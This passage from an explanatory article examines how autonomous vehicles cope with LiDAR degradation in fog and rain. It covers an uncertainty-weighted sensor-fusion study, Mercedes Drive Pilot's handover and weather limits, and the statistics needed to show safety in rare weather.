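If only part of the point cloud is degraded, discarding the LiDAR altogether wastes the rest. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, estimate reliability separately for each area of the camera image and of the LiDAR's view from above. During training, software damages the inputs and records the damage M in every cell, from 0 for intact to 1 for destroyed. The network then learns to predict an uncertainty V that follows

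log V_damaged = log V_clean + αM

With α = 3, complete damage should raise the uncertainty about 20-fold. The driving system gives less weight to uncertain cells. It also divides weight between the camera and LiDAR, always giving each sensor at least 15%.

The table shows the response to simulated LiDAR faults at the upper end of their severity range. Severity is the average damage over the whole scan.

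| Simulated fault | Severity | Rise in uncertainty | Change in LiDAR's share of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious points throughout the scan | 100% | 57.9 times | −0.47 |
| Blocked sector | 64% | 37.7 times | −0.33 |
| Loss with distance, as in rain or fog | 52% | 6.2 times | −0.10 |
| Measurement noise | 54% | 5.7 times | −0.16 |
| Dust-like false points | 18% | 3.2 times | −0.02 |

The system reacts strongly to a blocked sector but much less to fog-like loss, although the average damage is similar. A developer who tested it only with blocked sectors would expect too much of it in bad weather.

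Tao and colleagues tested the system in the CARLA driving simulator on 36 routes. The driving score, out of 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. With a corrupted LiDAR and a clean camera, the system scored 44.9, compared with 36.4 for TransFuser, an established way of combining the two sensors. With both sensors corrupted, the scores were 38.2 and 24.5. Each score is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points, so even the larger gain isn't statistically significant at the 5% level if the runs are independent.

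The comparison also leaves out the simplest alternative, which is to ignore the corrupted LiDAR and drive with the clean camera. The paper tests a camera-only system, but only with a corrupted camera. Its main results include no scores with both sensors clean, so they don't show how much the corruption reduced performance.

Fog poses a further problem because the weights given to the LiDAR and the camera always add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other even if both sensors are impaired. In tests that corrupted both inputs, the LiDAR's weight fell sharply while the camera's kept growing. A separate output estimates the uncertainty of the whole planned path and could trigger a slowdown, but the driving tests did not use it for this.

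Tao and colleagues report several limitations. The uncertainty estimate hardly changes when camera colours shift. When the signal is lost completely, the network saturates, meaning its inputs lie outside the range in which its estimates are informative, and it can no longer distinguish reliable cells from unreliable ones. Tao and colleagues recommend an external sensor-health signal or a fallback policy for this case. Real faults may also differ from the simulated ones in appearance and duration.

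A vehicle that falls back on its other sensors when the LiDAR degrades must detect the degradation and check whether those sensors are still good enough. If it detects the degradation late, bad LiDAR points can influence the planned path, and if it raises a false alarm, it discards useful distance measurements.

### Handing over or stopping

Drive Pilot, a level 3 system, uses red lights and a sound to signal that the person in the driver's seat must take over, then tightens the seat belt. If the person doesn't respond within ten seconds, the system brakes the car to a standstill with the hazard lights on, unlocks the doors and, if possible, calls for help.

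At its top speed of 65 km/h, the car can travel 180 m during those ten seconds. The alarm must therefore come while the sensors can still support at least ten more seconds of driving and the stop that may follow. Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023), whose text dates from 2019, explains that the system keeps avoiding collisions during this time and does not rely on the person to handle an emergency. Overlapping sensors are meant to compensate if one sensor fails, but fog is a harder case because it can impair the LiDAR and the cameras together.

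The vehicle also has to check whether the person can take over, which Drive Pilot does with a camera. A false alarm interrupts someone who may be watching a film, and people could learn to respond slowly if false alarms are frequent. If the alarm comes late, the person has to take control in weather that is already too difficult for the system.

Stopping also carries risk. Drive Pilot cannot change lanes by itself, so if the occupant doesn't respond, the car will normally stop in its lane. In fog, other drivers then have to detect a stationary car.

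### Drive Pilot's weather limits and availability

Mercedes-Benz avoids most of these problems by not letting the system drive in difficult weather. The manual lists darkness, low outside temperatures and precipitation among the conditions that can make it unavailable. Switching on the rear fog lights also makes it unavailable, so the driver's own judgement of the fog matters too. Mercedes-Benz calls LiDAR indispensable for the system but adds a wetness sensor in the wheel arch, so the car doesn't have to infer a wet road from missing LiDAR points. According to its 2019 description, the system also monitors how well its sensors perform. In heavy rain, snowstorms or heavy fog, it does not activate or it prompts the driver to take over.

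The low speed also adds margin. With the braking and LiDAR assumed in the earlier fog table, a car at 65 km/h needs 41 m to stop and could drive with visibility down to about 95 m. The real sensor may perform differently, but a system that normally does not operate in rain and stops within about 40 m is much less exposed to LiDAR degradation than one that drives at 130 km/h in all weather.

These limits also made the system less useful, and Mercedes-Benz has stopped offering it on its latest models. electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026) reported in January that the revised S-Class would not have it. 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from November, says neither the revised S-Class nor the revised EQS offers it. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the decision to rising costs,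 limited usefulness and changes among suppliers.

The replacement assists a driver who has to keep watching the road. 快科技 lists 27 sensors for the new S-Class: 10 cameras, 5 radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors. The list includes no LiDAR, so sales of these cars will add nothing to the evidence about LiDAR in use.

WardsAuto reported plans for a later level 3 system that works at up to 81 mph (130 km/h), but 快科技 reports that the company's technology chief now wants to skip level 3 and expects driverless level 4 cars only after 2030. A faster system would need new evidence about fog, because good results in slow traffic and clear weather wouldn't show how it performs at higher speeds in fog.

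### Recall and service records

Safety authorities publish recalls, investigations and manufacturers' service notices, which can reveal problems that a company's own publications leave out. A record is evidence about LiDAR degradation only if it identifies the sensor's state, the conditions and the effect on the vehicle's behaviour. A record that a vehicle failed to brake in rain is not enough, because the cause could be the camera, the planning software or the wet road.

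In June 2025, Mercedes-Benz USA announced a software update that made its Drive Pilot system available in more situations, including certain construction zones (Mercedes-Benz USA, 2025). The notice, which is in the files of the US road safety authority, NHTSA, describes a service campaign and does not identify LiDAR degradation as the cause of a failure or crash.

An update that lets the system drive in more places changes its exposure, so the manufacturer has to check whether the residual risk estimate made at release still applies. The new situations may also contain objects that the detector rarely encountered before, such as barriers and parked machinery.

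### Why a low crash rate doesn't show safety in fog

Robotaxi companies such as Waymo, whose vehicles carry LiDAR, publish comparisons of their crash rates with those of human drivers. A large fleet can provide good evidence about its average crash rate this way, but that average is very weak evidence about its crash rate in rare weather.

In a hypothetical example, a fleet drives 100 million km and has 20 injury crashes, where human drivers on the same roads would have 100. Fog would normally affect 0.5% of the fleet's distance, but the operator suspends service for most of it, which leaves 0.1%. Human drivers crash twice as often in fog as on average.

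| | All driving | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 100 million km | 0.1 million km |
| Crashes expected with human drivers | 100 | 0.2 |
| Crashes of the fleet | 20 | 0 |
| Upper bound on the fleet's crash rate, relative to human drivers (95%) | 0.29 | 15 |

The fleet is clearly safer than human drivers on average, but the data do not rule out that in fog it is up to 15 times as dangerous as human drivers. To show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers there, the fleet would have to drive 1.5 million km in fog without a crash. Under the same suspension policy, that would take 1.5 billion km of driving in total.

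Suspending service in fog is a legitimate way to protect people. The resulting crash rate supports a claim about the whole service, including its decisions to stop driving, but not about the detector's performance in fog. The operator therefore can't use it to justify driving in weather that the fleet used to avoid. The vehicles most exposed are those already on the road when fog forms, so the time from the first sign of fog until the last car stops is an important part of the evidence.

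Suspending service in rain also affects the comparison with human drivers. If 10% of human driving and 15% of human crashes happen in rain, the overall human crash rate is about 6% higher than the rate in dry weather. A fair comparison with a fleet that doesn't drive in rain would exclude those crashes and kilometres.

Interpreting a system's crash record requires knowing the conditions in which it may drive. The California DMV requires manufacturers to identify these conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD), before they can offer a system to the public. But an ODD that permits driving in light fog doesn't show how many kilometres the fleet drove in fog.

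### What vehicles would have to log

Ordinary vehicle data can fall far short of the evidence needed, as Drive Pilot's records show. The car stores the times at which control passes between the driver and the system and at which the system asks the driver to take over. According to Mercedes-Benz, the car doesn't send these data to the manufacturer, although a workshop can read them out at the owner's request. The times don't identify the cause of a takeover request, which could be a tunnel, an emergency vehicle or the driver's dark sunglasses rather than sensor degradation.

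A separate recorder stores sensor data from certain crashes and near-crashes. These data can help explain an accident, but they don't include the number of harmless drives, which is needed to calculate a rate. The recorder could also fail to record a near miss if its trigger depends on detecting the object that the LiDAR missed.

The monitoring that Clause 13 of ISO 21448 requires could correct the estimate of residual risk if the vehicles logged each part of the calculation.

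| Part of the calculation | Data to log |
|---|---|
| How often a condition occurs | Time and distance by visibility, rain rate and speed, plus refused activations and suspended trips |
| How often the detector fails in it | Distance at first detection and longest run of misses for each obstacle in the vehicle's path |
| How well the alarm works | Start of the degradation, time and cause of the alarm, the response, and whether cleaning restored the points |
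| How often an error causes harm | Braking, distance to the following vehicle, and any collision or injury |

Misses are the hardest events to log because the vehicle can't detect them as they happen. After the detector finds a stationary car at 25 m, software can check the earlier data to see whether it should have found the car at 60 m. Camera and radar recordings can reveal other misses, but an object that all the sensors missed may leave no trace. The manufacturer therefore also needs people to inspect a random sample of ordinary drives, with extra samples from bad weather. Checking some of these drives against independent visibility measurements would show how often the alarm failed to detect fog.

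The earlier fog target shows how such data could change the estimate. It assumed that one approach to a stationary car in 200 happens in dense fog and allowed a dangerous run of misses in 0.2% of those approaches. Fog then contributes 10⁻⁵ per approach. Suppose the fleet logs 100,000 approaches, of which 1,000 are in dense fog, and finds a dangerous run in six of them. The updated contribution is

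0.01 × 0.006 = 6 × 10⁻⁵

or six times the estimate made at release. Fog was twice as common as assumed and the failures in it three times as frequent, but a manufacturer that logged only failures couldn't tell these two causes apart. If the approaches are independent, the 95% range for the contribution is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, entirely above the original figure. The manufacturer would then have a reason to lower the permitted speed in fog or exclude it before anyone is injured.
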